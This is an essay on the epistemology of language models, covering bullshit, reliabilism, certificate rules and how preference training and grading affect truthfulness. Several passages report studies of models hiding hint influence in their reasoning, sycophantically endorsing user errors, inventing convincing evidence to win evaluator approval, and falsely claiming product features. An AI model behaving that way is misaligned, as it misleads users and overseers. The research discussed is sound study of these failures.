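In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and his colleagues call it *soft* bullshit when the speaker is merely indifferent to truth, and *hard* bullshit when he also tries to mislead people about his aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to produce convincing text.

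Almotahari thinks even calling models bullshitters may be too charitable. A human bullshitter knows that truth ought to govern what people assert and ignores this norm, which is partly why we blame him. If models don't understand the norm, they are not flouting it.

The charge of indifference to truth fits text prediction better than it fits current training as a whole. It also treats indifference as a property of the whole system, but a model's sensitivity to truth can vary from one question to the next. When a model switches to the wrong answer that a user prefers, as in the sycophancy tests by Ying and colleagues, it is closer to Frankfurt's liar if it still represents the right answer, and closer to a gullible person if the user has changed its view. The text would look the same if the model were indifferent, so finding false sentences in it isn't enough to establish the charge.

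### Whether a model can give its reasons

When Ben asked Ana for her reason, she cited the FDA's alert. A model can cite the alert too, but the alert may not have influenced its answer. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before answering, which helps researchers investigate whether the reasons a model cites influenced its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer A. If a model chose A only when the hint was there, the hint had presumably influenced it. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, frequently failed to mention it, with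 disclosure rates as low as 25 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same failure across several families of models, to very different degrees. A Claude Sonnet model judged 69.7 per cent of the written reasoning faithful, while an automatic method that relied partly on matching word patterns judged 82.6 per cent faithful. The two disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which indicate the answer somebody prefers, with a gap of 43 points. The models' measured candour therefore depends partly on which judge decides what counts as admitting an influence. Both figures are far above 25 per cent, but the models and judges differed, so this doesn't show that models have become more candid.

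Models disclosed social pressure less often than hints that invited them to break a rule. *Lie to Me* also reports that models sometimes showed awareness of a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer that the user sees. The paper gives the size of this gap as only a rough indication, because the researchers measured it by keyword search. Even reading all of the reasoning might mislead a user, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes another 2026 study that used probes on models' activations and found that models sometimes settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning as if they were still undecided.

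People are also bad at identifying the causes of their opinions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the one furthest to the right. Almost all of them denied that position had influenced them and cited the stockings' quality instead. Nobody concluded that the shoppers couldn't make assertions, and requiring speakers to know the causes of their opinions would exclude most people.

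A stated reason can also support a claim when it isn't what led the speaker to believe it. If Ana says that the risk is low because the health records show few cases, her premise supports her claim and Ben can check it, even if she formed her opinion by listening to a senior colleague. The hidden cause matters when Ben can't check the premise and has to rely on her judgment. If a model would have said the opposite had the professor's note favoured answer B, Ben has very little reason to rely on its judgment, however good its reasoning looks.

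When Ana gives a reason for her claim, she also accepts that the claim loses support if the reason fails. Researchers can test whether a model accepts this too without finding out what originally caused its answer. They could tell the model that its only source contains invented data, and see whether it withdraws the claim and everything it inferred from the claim. Muhammad's small study, in which a model didn't clearly acknowledge its withdrawals, included a roughly similar test. In another test, he pushed the model to restate its policy view in morally loaded words, which could commit it to more than it had first said. A larger study would need to compare models with people, who also find ways to keep a conclusion after the argument for it fails.

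### A certificate in place of a speaker

If it is hard to find a speaker in the model who can answer for a claim, one alternative is to require that the claim come with its grounds. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes this for high-stakes subjects, including health, liberty and public debate. Under his rule, an AI system may categorically state or deny something only if it can present a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest, and otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The rule doesn't depend on whether models can assert.

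Jülich adapts the rule from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that a number with a certain property exists unless they have a way to produce one, or assert "P or not P" unless they have a way to establish one side. Brouwer held this because he identified mathematical truth with what people have constructed, a view Jülich doesn't adopt. "Undetermined" means that the system isn't entitled to a verdict, but the claim may still be true or false.

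In his example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a fictional cabinet secretary, Brat Fable, has committed serious corruption in leasing oil reserves. An institution has already declared what the claim requires, including a benefit of at least $500,000. The citizen asks once when only rumours and a few records exist, and again after a congressional committee publishes its report.

| Requirement | First query | Second query |
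|---|---|---|
| Fable held the office | Authenticated records show it | Unchanged |
| He awarded the leases | Authenticated records show it | Unchanged |
| He received the payments | Records are incomplete | Subpoenaed records show it |
| The terms were below market value | No adequate valuation | New valuation shows it |
| The payments came to at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000, so open | Between $760,000 and $840,000, so met |
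| He gave the favourable terms in exchange for the payments | No official finding | The committee finds that he did |
| **Output** | **Undetermined** | **Asserted, with certificate** |

After the first query, the chatbot lists which requirements are still open and what kind of evidence could settle them. After the second, it states the verdict and gives its grounds. The citizen can accept all the evidence and still ask who chose $500,000, and why. If an ordinary chatbot had answered "It is likely that he was corrupt", she would have had no such figure to dispute.

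A denial is harder to justify. Failing to find a bribe doesn't show that there wasn't one, and even clearing Fable of every known payment doesn't rule out undocumented ones. For a denial, Jülich therefore requires a certificate that rules out every way the declared standard could be met. He suggests that systems also assess allegations that name a particular act and payment, because disproving one necessary part is enough to refute them.

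He also proves that many settings require the third status. If a system answered every question in its scope with yes or no, with a certificate establishing each answer, it would be a procedure for deciding all those questions. Where no such procedure exists within the available time and resources, the system must give some answers without proper certificates, treat a lack of proof as disproof, drop the hard questions from its scope or sometimes abstain. The proof's assumptions are strict, and Jülich doesn't claim that the corruption case meets them, because a later inquiry can overturn a committee's finding but not a proof.

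The arrangement fills much of the role that Brandom gave to a speaker who can defend her entitlements. The committee answers for its finding, the auditors for their checks and the institution for its threshold, and citizens can sanction all of them without sanctioning the model. Jülich insists that a certificate supplies grounds but not responsibility, which somebody still has to accept. Whether the output complies with the rule depends constitutively on decisions such as the choice of $500,000, much as membership of UpToDate's category D depends on its editors, but whether Fable took the money does not depend on such decisions in this way.

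Certificates take time and money to produce, and a system that can't produce one has to abstain. The system must also know exactly which claim it is about to make. Jülich leaves this problem unsolved for free-flowing text and suggests templates that fix the claim in advance. A model can also imply a verdict through its choice of facts, and the rule covers that implication only if the system identifies it as a claim. It is also unclear how many citizens would use the certificates. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to check an answer. He takes this as a reason to require the grounds before the system speaks, but the result also suggests that auditors would do most of the checking.

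Abstaining can do harm too. A benefits office may have to decide a case by a legal deadline whatever the system returns, and people with patchy records would get "Undetermined" more often than others. When the question is about a named person, a verdict that stays undetermined for years can look like an accusation.

Before a system could certify that the triptan combination is "dangerous", people would have to decide what rate of serotonin syndrome counts as dangerous and which bodies' findings are eligible. If the FDA's alert and the American Headache Society's review were both eligible, and the rules treated them as settling the question in opposite ways, the system would have to return "Undetermined", even though a doctor would still have to choose a treatment for her patient.

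The certificate is also only as reliable as the institutions behind it. If Fable's friends or enemies controlled the committee, they could release selected records to clear or convict him, and the finding might still be eligible under the declared standard. Citizens could see from the certificate that the verdict rested on the committee, but they would need other evidence to discover that the committee was corrupt.

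## Reliability as a source of warrant

A corrupt committee could give citizens plenty of reasons, citing records and valuations, even if its way of reaching verdicts had little to do with whether they were true. Reliabilists think warrant depends on whether the process behind a verdict mostly yields truths. Their view is the main rival to the practice view of warrant, because a process could be reliable even if nobody had ever asked for a reason.

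### Warrant without reasons

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the theory its standard form. He noticed that perception, memory and good reasoning usually justify the beliefs they produce, and that those beliefs are mostly true. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation don't justify beliefs, and they often produce false ones. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, and beliefs based on a good look are true more often than those based on a glimpse.

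Goldman didn't assume that people can say what justifies their beliefs. Suppose Ana learned from a careful textbook that two drugs interact but has since forgotten where she read it, so she has no evidence to offer if asked. Goldman would still call her belief justified, because it came from good evidence and her memory preserved it. She could cite her good memory as a reason, as Sellars would want, but Goldman doesn't require her to think of it.

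Memory and reasoning can't turn false inputs into truths, so Goldman asked only that they be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that they mostly give true outputs when their inputs are true. For an output to be justified, the inputs must be justified too. A model that summarises documents faithfully has this kind of reliability. If someone gives it a forged drug trial, its summary will probably be false, but the error will come from the trial.

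### The model's warrant and the reader's

The processes in Goldman's theory end in "states of believing", so the theory gives a model warrant of its own only if the model has beliefs or something very like them. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are one way to look for such states. If a model has none, its outputs can still be accurate or inaccurate, like a thermometer's readings, but the model itself is neither justified nor unjustified.

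Ben certainly has beliefs, so if he accepts a model's answer, we can ask whether *he* has warrant. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. By that rule, Ben may use the same process whether he is reading an excellent model or a poor one, if the screens look alike. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg rejects the rule for beliefs that people get from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes his example, in which a speaker forms a belief in a way that falls just short of justification and passes it on. The hearer processes the remark faultlessly, but Goldberg thinks her belief is unjustified too, because the speaker's process wasn't reliable enough.

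If we extend Goldberg's proposal to models, Ben's warrant can depend on a model's accuracy even if the model has no warrant itself. Ben could also lack warrant when the model has it, for example if a colleague he trusts mistakenly told him that this model invents interactions. He would then have good reason to doubt its answers, even if they were accurate.

### Which process to measure

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 950 right. Sixty of the questions are about rare drug interactions, and it gets 40 of those right. Ten of the sixty involve a migraine drug, including one that Ben also asks. The model answers him correctly. The reliability of the process behind this answer depends on how we describe it:

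| Description of the process | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a medical question | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Answering a question about a rare drug interaction | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Answering a question about a rare interaction with a migraine drug | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Answering this exact question | 1 of 1 | 100% |

If warrant requires a reliability of, say, 80 per cent, the same answer has warrant under three of these descriptions and lacks it under the fourth. Philosophers call this the **generality problem**. Goldman raised it himself, and Conee and Feldman pressed it in 1998. They insist that a solution must be principled, so a reliabilist can't choose a description because it gives the verdict she wants.

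More data wouldn't solve the problem. Nine right answers out of ten is weak evidence of a 90 per cent success rate, since a model that is right two-thirds of the time would do at least that well on about one in ten such tests. Asking a million questions of each kind would give much more precise success rates, but the rates could still differ, and someone would have to decide which one matters.

James Beebe proposed starting with all the cases that use the same information-processing procedure and narrowing the class until no further division makes a statistical difference to reliability. "Medical questions" is too broad by this test, because the model does worse on rare drug interactions. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that the narrowing may continue until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones, in which case "reliably formed" means no more than "true". For example,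 if an engineer removes the randomness from a language model's choice of tokens, the model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so its reliability on each exact prompt will be 0 or 100 per cent.

Jack Lyons suggests describing the process by its algorithm and by the variables that affect the algorithm in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. In a language model, one such variable might be how often the training text mentioned a drug pair. If so, 67 per cent would be a better estimate for Ben's question than 95 per cent, unless the training text discussed migraine drugs more often than other drugs in rare interactions. This approach seems the most promising, but researchers would need to know much more about how models retrieve facts to apply it.

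Olsson looks instead to how people ordinarily describe things. When psychologists asked people to name objects, the answers were overwhelmingly words at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". People also tend to agree on how a character in a film clip arrived at a belief. But it isn't obvious that they would agree on whether to say that Ben "asked a chatbot" or "asked a chatbot about a rare interaction", since both are true. Unlike Lyons's approach, this one also makes warrant depend constitutively on a human practice if ordinary habits of description determine which process counts, though the practice is one of classifying processes rather than giving reasons.

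Goldman later used an example to play down the problem. Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can tell that her method is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. This is true, but if she misses most shots from the corner, Henry should find out where she is standing before he bets on her. Ben should likewise use the narrowest class of questions for which he has good data. That is sensible advice about evidence, but it doesn't settle which class determines whether Ben's belief has warrant.

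Reliability also changes over time. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable than they were twenty years ago, which leaves it unclear over what period a reliabilist should measure reliability. A model may become less reliable about drugs as new ones reach the market, and its developer may replace it with a different model under the same name.

### Norman and Truetemp

Internalists, who hold that warrant requires reasons the believer can reach by reflection, think reliability isn't enough. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Nothing accompanies the belief, not even a mental picture. BonJour thought the belief was unjustified.

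Keith Lehrer offered a similar case in 1990. A surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees and accepts this, though he has no idea why the thought came to him and hasn't looked at a thermometer. He is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows the temperature.

One reliabilist reply comes from Goldman, who later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and call a belief justified if its source resembles something on the reliable list. Clairvoyance resembles the processes they consider unreliable, so they judge Norman unjustified even after BonJour has told them that his power works. This explains people's reaction, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

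Lyons adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and whose results don't come from reasoning the believer can observe in herself. Eyesight qualifies, but a surgeon's implant doesn't, and neither does clairvoyance acquired from radioactive waste. A third reply is that Norman's belief has some initial justification, but something else defeats it. For example, he might know enough about the world to doubt that anyone is clairvoyant. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no such evidence, so this reply must find the defeating factor elsewhere.

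Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case depends on a "highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility". Norman seems irresponsible if he bets his savings on the President's whereabouts, but we might criticise the bet without agreeing that his belief lacked what a belief needs to count as knowledge.

Even if BonJour and Lehrer are right, their examples don't support the practice view. Truetemp at first lacks evidence that the temperatures that occur to him are accurate, but he could get it alone by writing each one down and then reading a thermometer. After fifty matches he would have an excellent reason to trust these thoughts, even though nobody had challenged him or listened to his defence. A defender of the practice view would have to add that only someone who has argued with others can have reasons at all, which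 is close to the claim that Davidson's argument about error failed to establish.

### A model in Norman's place

Now suppose that a model has beliefs and tells Ben that two drugs interact. It gets about 97 per cent of such questions right, but it can't identify a source and has no information about its own accuracy.

The reply about lists gives unstable results here. A programmer who uses models every day may have put them on her approved list, while a librarian who keeps looking for books that models have invented may have rejected them. On one version of the theory, the sentence "the model's belief is justified" is true if the process that produced the belief is on the *speaker's* list, so it could be true when the programmer says it and false when the librarian does. Claims about warrant would then depend on people's opinions of reliability instead of on reliability, and reliabilism would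 lose much of what made it a rival to the practice view.

On Lyons's account, the model may do better than Norman. Its ability developed through learning, and we could perhaps count the network's design as an innate constraint. If it answers without writing out its reasoning, there are no steps for it to observe. But the model probably has more evidence against itself than Norman did, since its training text probably includes many reports of language models making things up. Those reports concern other models, so they may not defeat a belief about drugs, but they would give the model a reason to check its own test results.

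It is hard to call the model irresponsible, because it may not be the kind of thing that has responsibilities. Ben is much easier to call irresponsible if he changes a prescription knowing nothing about the model's record. So people who are uneasy about the model's answer may be reacting to Ben's position rather than the model's.

Truetemp is more like a language model than Norman is, because the surgeon designed the device to be accurate, just as engineers adjust a model until it gives more right answers. The surgeon has good grounds to believe what Truetemp says about the temperature, even though Truetemp has none. Someone who has tested a model carefully can likewise have good grounds to believe its answers, even if the model has none.

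### Accuracy without judgement

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but not the internalist one. He compares their position to Sosa's animal knowledge. In his view, a model passes on information that people have already justified, but has no access to the reasons for it. He worries that people who rely on models will stop learning the reasons for themselves.

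Hila acknowledges that people also depend heavily on reliable sources they can't check. Commuters crossing a bridge trust the engineers, and the engineers trust equations that other people worked out. He claims that somebody in the chain must have understood the grounds. Much human knowledge did begin that way, but the claim is less convincing as a requirement on all of it. Hila says that if a model finds a new pattern in data, a person has to explain the pattern before it counts as knowledge, since otherwise we couldn't distinguish it from noise. But researchers can often distinguish a pattern from noise by testing it on new cases, even when nobody can explain it.

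Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word *Epistemia* for the condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They object to this condition, which they say persists even when a model's answers are accurate. A reliabilist could agree that the user has exercised no judgement and still hold that her belief has warrant, just as someone who reads a good clock can have a warranted belief about the time without exercising much judgement.

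They also claim that models can't monitor their own uncertainty or withhold an answer. Models do decline some questions, but reliabilists should take the complaint seriously wherever it is true. If the model in the table had declined all 60 questions about rare interactions, it would have been right on 910 of the 940 it answered, or 97 per cent.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person supported by colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model on its own. People also reason badly on their own, and become reliable largely through written records, replication and review. A telescope contributes to astronomy even though it doesn't see as an astronomer does.

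Cabitza and Colombo ask us to compare two clinicians who use the same model. One uses only the model. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's text and displays conflicts between sources. She must also verify and countersign each claim before it enters a patient's record. The model is the same, but the second arrangement leaves a trail that others can inspect and makes it clear who is responsible.

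Her arrangement is surely better, but reliabilism can explain much of the improvement. Suppose the model gives 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones about rare interactions, and her checks stop 15 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. Then 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones reach the record, which raises the share of recorded claims that are true from 67 to 88 per cent. If she signed everything without reading it, the hospital would know whom to blame, but still only 67 per cent of the recorded claims would be true.

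Cabitza and Colombo make a stronger claim. They call the practice around the model "not compensatory but constitutive", meaning that a claim first acquires its epistemic status there. To test this, we would need to compare two equally accurate arrangements, only one of which lets the clinician inspect the sources. Many people would say that she has better warrant if she can inspect them. A reliabilist can answer that she would then notice when a guideline was out of date or didn't apply to her patient, so the two arrangements wouldn't stay equally accurate for long. Even if we stipulate that they would, seeing the sources lets her explain the claim to her patient, but this looks more like better understanding than better warrant.

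### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Computer simulations raised the same question before language models did. A simulation may involve so many steps that no person could check them all. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that scientists can be justified in believing its results anyway, provided the simulation is reliable. They called this view **computational reliabilism**, and Durán later applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma.

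Durán and Formanek listed four sources of support for calling a simulation reliable. Take a program that predicts how a drug spreads through the body:

- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and researchers compare its predictions with drug levels in patients' blood.
- **Robustness:** researchers change the assumptions slightly and see whether the prediction survives.
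- **History:** they look at how well this program and similar ones have worked before.
- **Expertise:** specialists judge whether the program uses suitable methods and assumptions.

Only part of this carries over to language models. Researchers can compare a model's answers with known facts, reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and keep records of past successes. But no equation specifies what a language model ought to say about drugs, so there is little for programmers to verify. Rewording a question also can't reveal an error that the model repeats under every wording.

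If a belief is justified because the simulation is reliable, the four kinds of support are only evidence that it is justified. If scientists need that support before they may believe the result, the theory adds an internalist requirement to reliability. That requirement seems right for a doctor choosing a treatment, because a reliable program is of little use to her if she can't tell it from an unreliable one.

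### Instrument or informant

Computational reliabilism treats a model as an instrument, but people usually talk to it as if it were a speaker. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses Edward Craig's distinction between mere sources and informants, which Miranda Fricker developed. A *mere source*, such as a thermometer, provides information without taking part in a conversation. An *informant* is someone whose word we can take, and we may ask whether she is sincere and well placed to know.

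Whether a model is an instrument or an informant affects when Ben may trust it. He may trust an instrument if somebody has tested it in conditions like his. Some philosophers think he may trust an informant unless he has a reason not to, while others think he needs positive evidence that she is reliable. If a model were an informant and the first group were right, Ben could believe its answer about a rare interaction without knowing its record. That seems too permissive for a system that is wrong a third of the time on such questions. Trust without evidence is more plausible between people, who often recognize when they don't know enough to answer and may suffer if they mislead others.

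According to Petruzella, most users already treat models as informants. They argue with a model, which nobody does with a thermometer, and they take its "I was mistaken" as a real correction and become annoyed when it is evasive. He thinks this behavior commits them to treating the model's claims as testimony, unless they are only pretending.

But Ben might challenge a model for the same reason that he would take a second blood-pressure reading. Researchers can measure whether the challenge helps. It helps only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones, which is not true of the model that always changed its answer. A model is therefore an unusual instrument, since its readings include replies to questions about its readings, but Ben can rely on those replies without taking anyone's word.

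Petruzella's main complaint is that people accept what models write about history or law but dismiss what they write about their own inner states. Reliabilism gives a principled reason to treat the two somewhat differently. Researchers can check a model's dates against the historical record, but nobody has an independent record of what, if anything, it feels. Petruzella grants that this asymmetry is real but thinks it less decisive than it looks. He is right at least that a process isn't unreliable just because nobody has tested it. Without a test, we should suspend judgement about models' reports of their inner states rather than conclude that they are false.

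### Who supplies the right answers

A user can't establish a model's reliability just by consulting the model. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates without any evidence that it works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one explanation of what is wrong with her reasoning is that her investigation could never have shown the gauge to be unreliable. Similarly, a user who checked a model's answers simply by believing them would mark every answer correct, however inaccurate the model was.

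She needs a reference whose answers can differ from the model's, and this gives the practice view its strongest reply. Somebody had to decide which 950 answers were right. For drug interactions, researchers did this by reading records, arguing about diagnoses and criticising one another's methods. Hila holds that humans will remain the standard for verifying the truth until AI has reflective knowledge. A defender of the practice view can conclude that reliabilism still depends on justificatory practice, but to establish the answer key rather than to justify the model's answer.

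The reply is correct about measurement, since nobody could have reported that the model was right 95 per cent of the time without relying on some such practice. But reliability is how often the answers are true, not how often they match the key. Suppose researchers discover that the key was wrong about ten drug pairs, and that the model had given the true answer for all ten. Its score should have been 960. Correcting the score improves the researchers' estimate but doesn't make the model's earlier answers any more accurate. If reliability were agreement with the key, there would have been no error in the original score to discover, and correcting the key would have made the model more reliable.

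Goldman's theory already allows for this gap, because a belief can be justified without the believer or anyone else knowing that it is. The reference-answer argument shows that people depend on their practice to find out whether a model's answers have warrant. This evidential dependence doesn't imply constitutive dependence, just as relying on thermometers to find out the temperature doesn't imply that thermometers determine what the temperature is.

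The defender could ask how people know that their own references are any good. They test one method against another, but eventually they rely on eyesight and memory, which they can't test without using them. Everyone faces this difficulty. The philosopher James Van Cleve argued that if we may never rely on a method before establishing that it is reliable, we end up as sceptics about nearly everything. A community that checks its members' eyesight by asking other members to look also relies on eyesight. If this reliance doesn't make the colour of a vase depend on the community, an answer key doesn't make a model's accuracy depend on the people who wrote it.

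The reference need not be a human verdict. If a model forecasts rain, researchers can compare its forecasts with readings from a rain gauge. People built the gauge and chose how much water counts as rain, but they don't decide how much falls into it.

UpToDate's category D is an exception because its editors decide what belongs there. A model is reliable about the category only if its answers match their decisions. This is because the question is about what the editors decided, and it would be true however people graded the answers.

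## What training, grading and written policies treat as correct

People's grades can change what a model writes next, but not what UpToDate's editors decided or what a drug does to patients. Developers train models on raters' preferences and automatic checks, compare them by their test scores, and publish policies that describe the answers they want. None of these procedures can measure truth directly, so each uses a substitute, such as the answer raters like, the answer in the answer key or the program that passes the tests.

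### What raters prefer

To use raters' comparisons in preference training, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, that predicts which of two answers the raters will choose. The standard formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that half the raters will prefer each answer.

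Suppose a user asks how common serotonin syndrome is among people who take triptans with SSRIs. Answer A flatly says it is common. Answer B says it is rare, but that records may miss mild cases. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A because it sounds more confident, the scores must differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the false answer. The formula depends only on the raters' preferences, so the gap would be just as large in favour of the true answer if 70 raters had preferred that one.

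The developer next adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the model initially gives the false answer A 20 per cent of the time and answer B the rest. If β is 1, A's share rises to 37 per cent. If β is 3, it rises to 76 per cent, which is more often than raters chose A.

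A majority for the falsehood isn't always enough to make training favour it, because a few errors that nearly every rater recognises can outweigh many that fool a slight majority. Shapira and colleagues prove that when training pushes only weakly, whether it favours the falsehood depends on the log-odds that raters prefer it, averaged over many pairs of answers. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer the falsehood in each of nine pairs, and 95 per cent prefer the correction in a tenth. The nine mild preferences contribute 1.8 in total and the strong one contributes −2.9, so the average is negative and the reward favours the truth.

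Raters might favour an answer that repeats a user's mistake because the answer seems supportive, or because they share the mistake. Telling them to value truth helps only in the first case. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes how OpenAI gave this instruction to the 40 English-speaking workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper also points out that even what engineers call "ground truth", the reference against which they measure a model, is a human product, since people select the data and decide what to dismiss as noise.

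Munn and colleagues add that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would place the Earth at the centre of the universe. This shows how much a model's outputs derive from people, but it illustrates a limitation only because the Earth isn't at the centre. Raters from the same period would have approved of the machine's answer, which is a problem for Arai and Tsugawa's view that such feedback establishes truth.

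### Persuasive and agreeable falsehoods

The formula allows training to reward falsehood, but experiments have to show whether it does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They gave 35 hired evaluators three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Preference training raised the share of the model's answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 9 percentage points, but barely made the answers more accurate.

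Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of the earlier wrong answers and 65.1 per cent of the later ones. With a different reward model, built from ordinary chatbot users' preferences, acceptance rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Training the model to win approval had therefore made approval weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

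*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios in which an assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support, but could see only prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed the product had the feature. They compared a version of Llama-3-8B with the same model after preference training for immediate user satisfaction.

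| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row counts false claims, and the middle row counts claims without warrant, some of which could be true. Preference training increased both and raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent.

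Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A consistently honest model would score near 0, but so would a consistent liar, because its claims would track its beliefs in reverse. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, more than it had become confused about the products. Researchers can therefore test the charge that a model is indifferent to truth, although answer probabilities are a crude measure of its beliefs, and developers of leading models don't train only for immediate satisfaction.

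More recent work suggests that the effect varies a great deal between questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unfounded challenge. For each one they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selecting for high reward can therefore make a model more truthful where corrections score higher.

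Raters may like agreement less than the scores suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge answers in three large collections of human choices, rating how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. In a collection from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

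Some of that preference is harmless, because users are often right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the measured preference depends partly on whom researchers ask and how they ask. The standard set by raters' preferences therefore varies between datasets, and a developer who chooses a dataset also chooses which standard to train on.

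These findings don't exclude a large effect on models, because training can amplify a small preference, as in the worked example. Agreement can also arise without raters approving of the answers. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading against an answer key encourages false answers, because a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer the model knows. Such grading still seems closer to truth than asking people which answers they like.

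Language models are first trained to predict text, which can lead them to produce false answers even if the training text contains no errors. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model can give it reliably only if it appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its rate of false answers to such questions should be at least roughly the share of the facts that occur only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. It could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

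Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when it doesn't know scores 70, while the one that guesses scores 76 on average and looks better, despite making 24 false claims.

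Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (They print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and gets 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain. At 75 per cent confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Under this rule, the model that guesses in the earlier example would score 4, while the one that abstains would still score 70.

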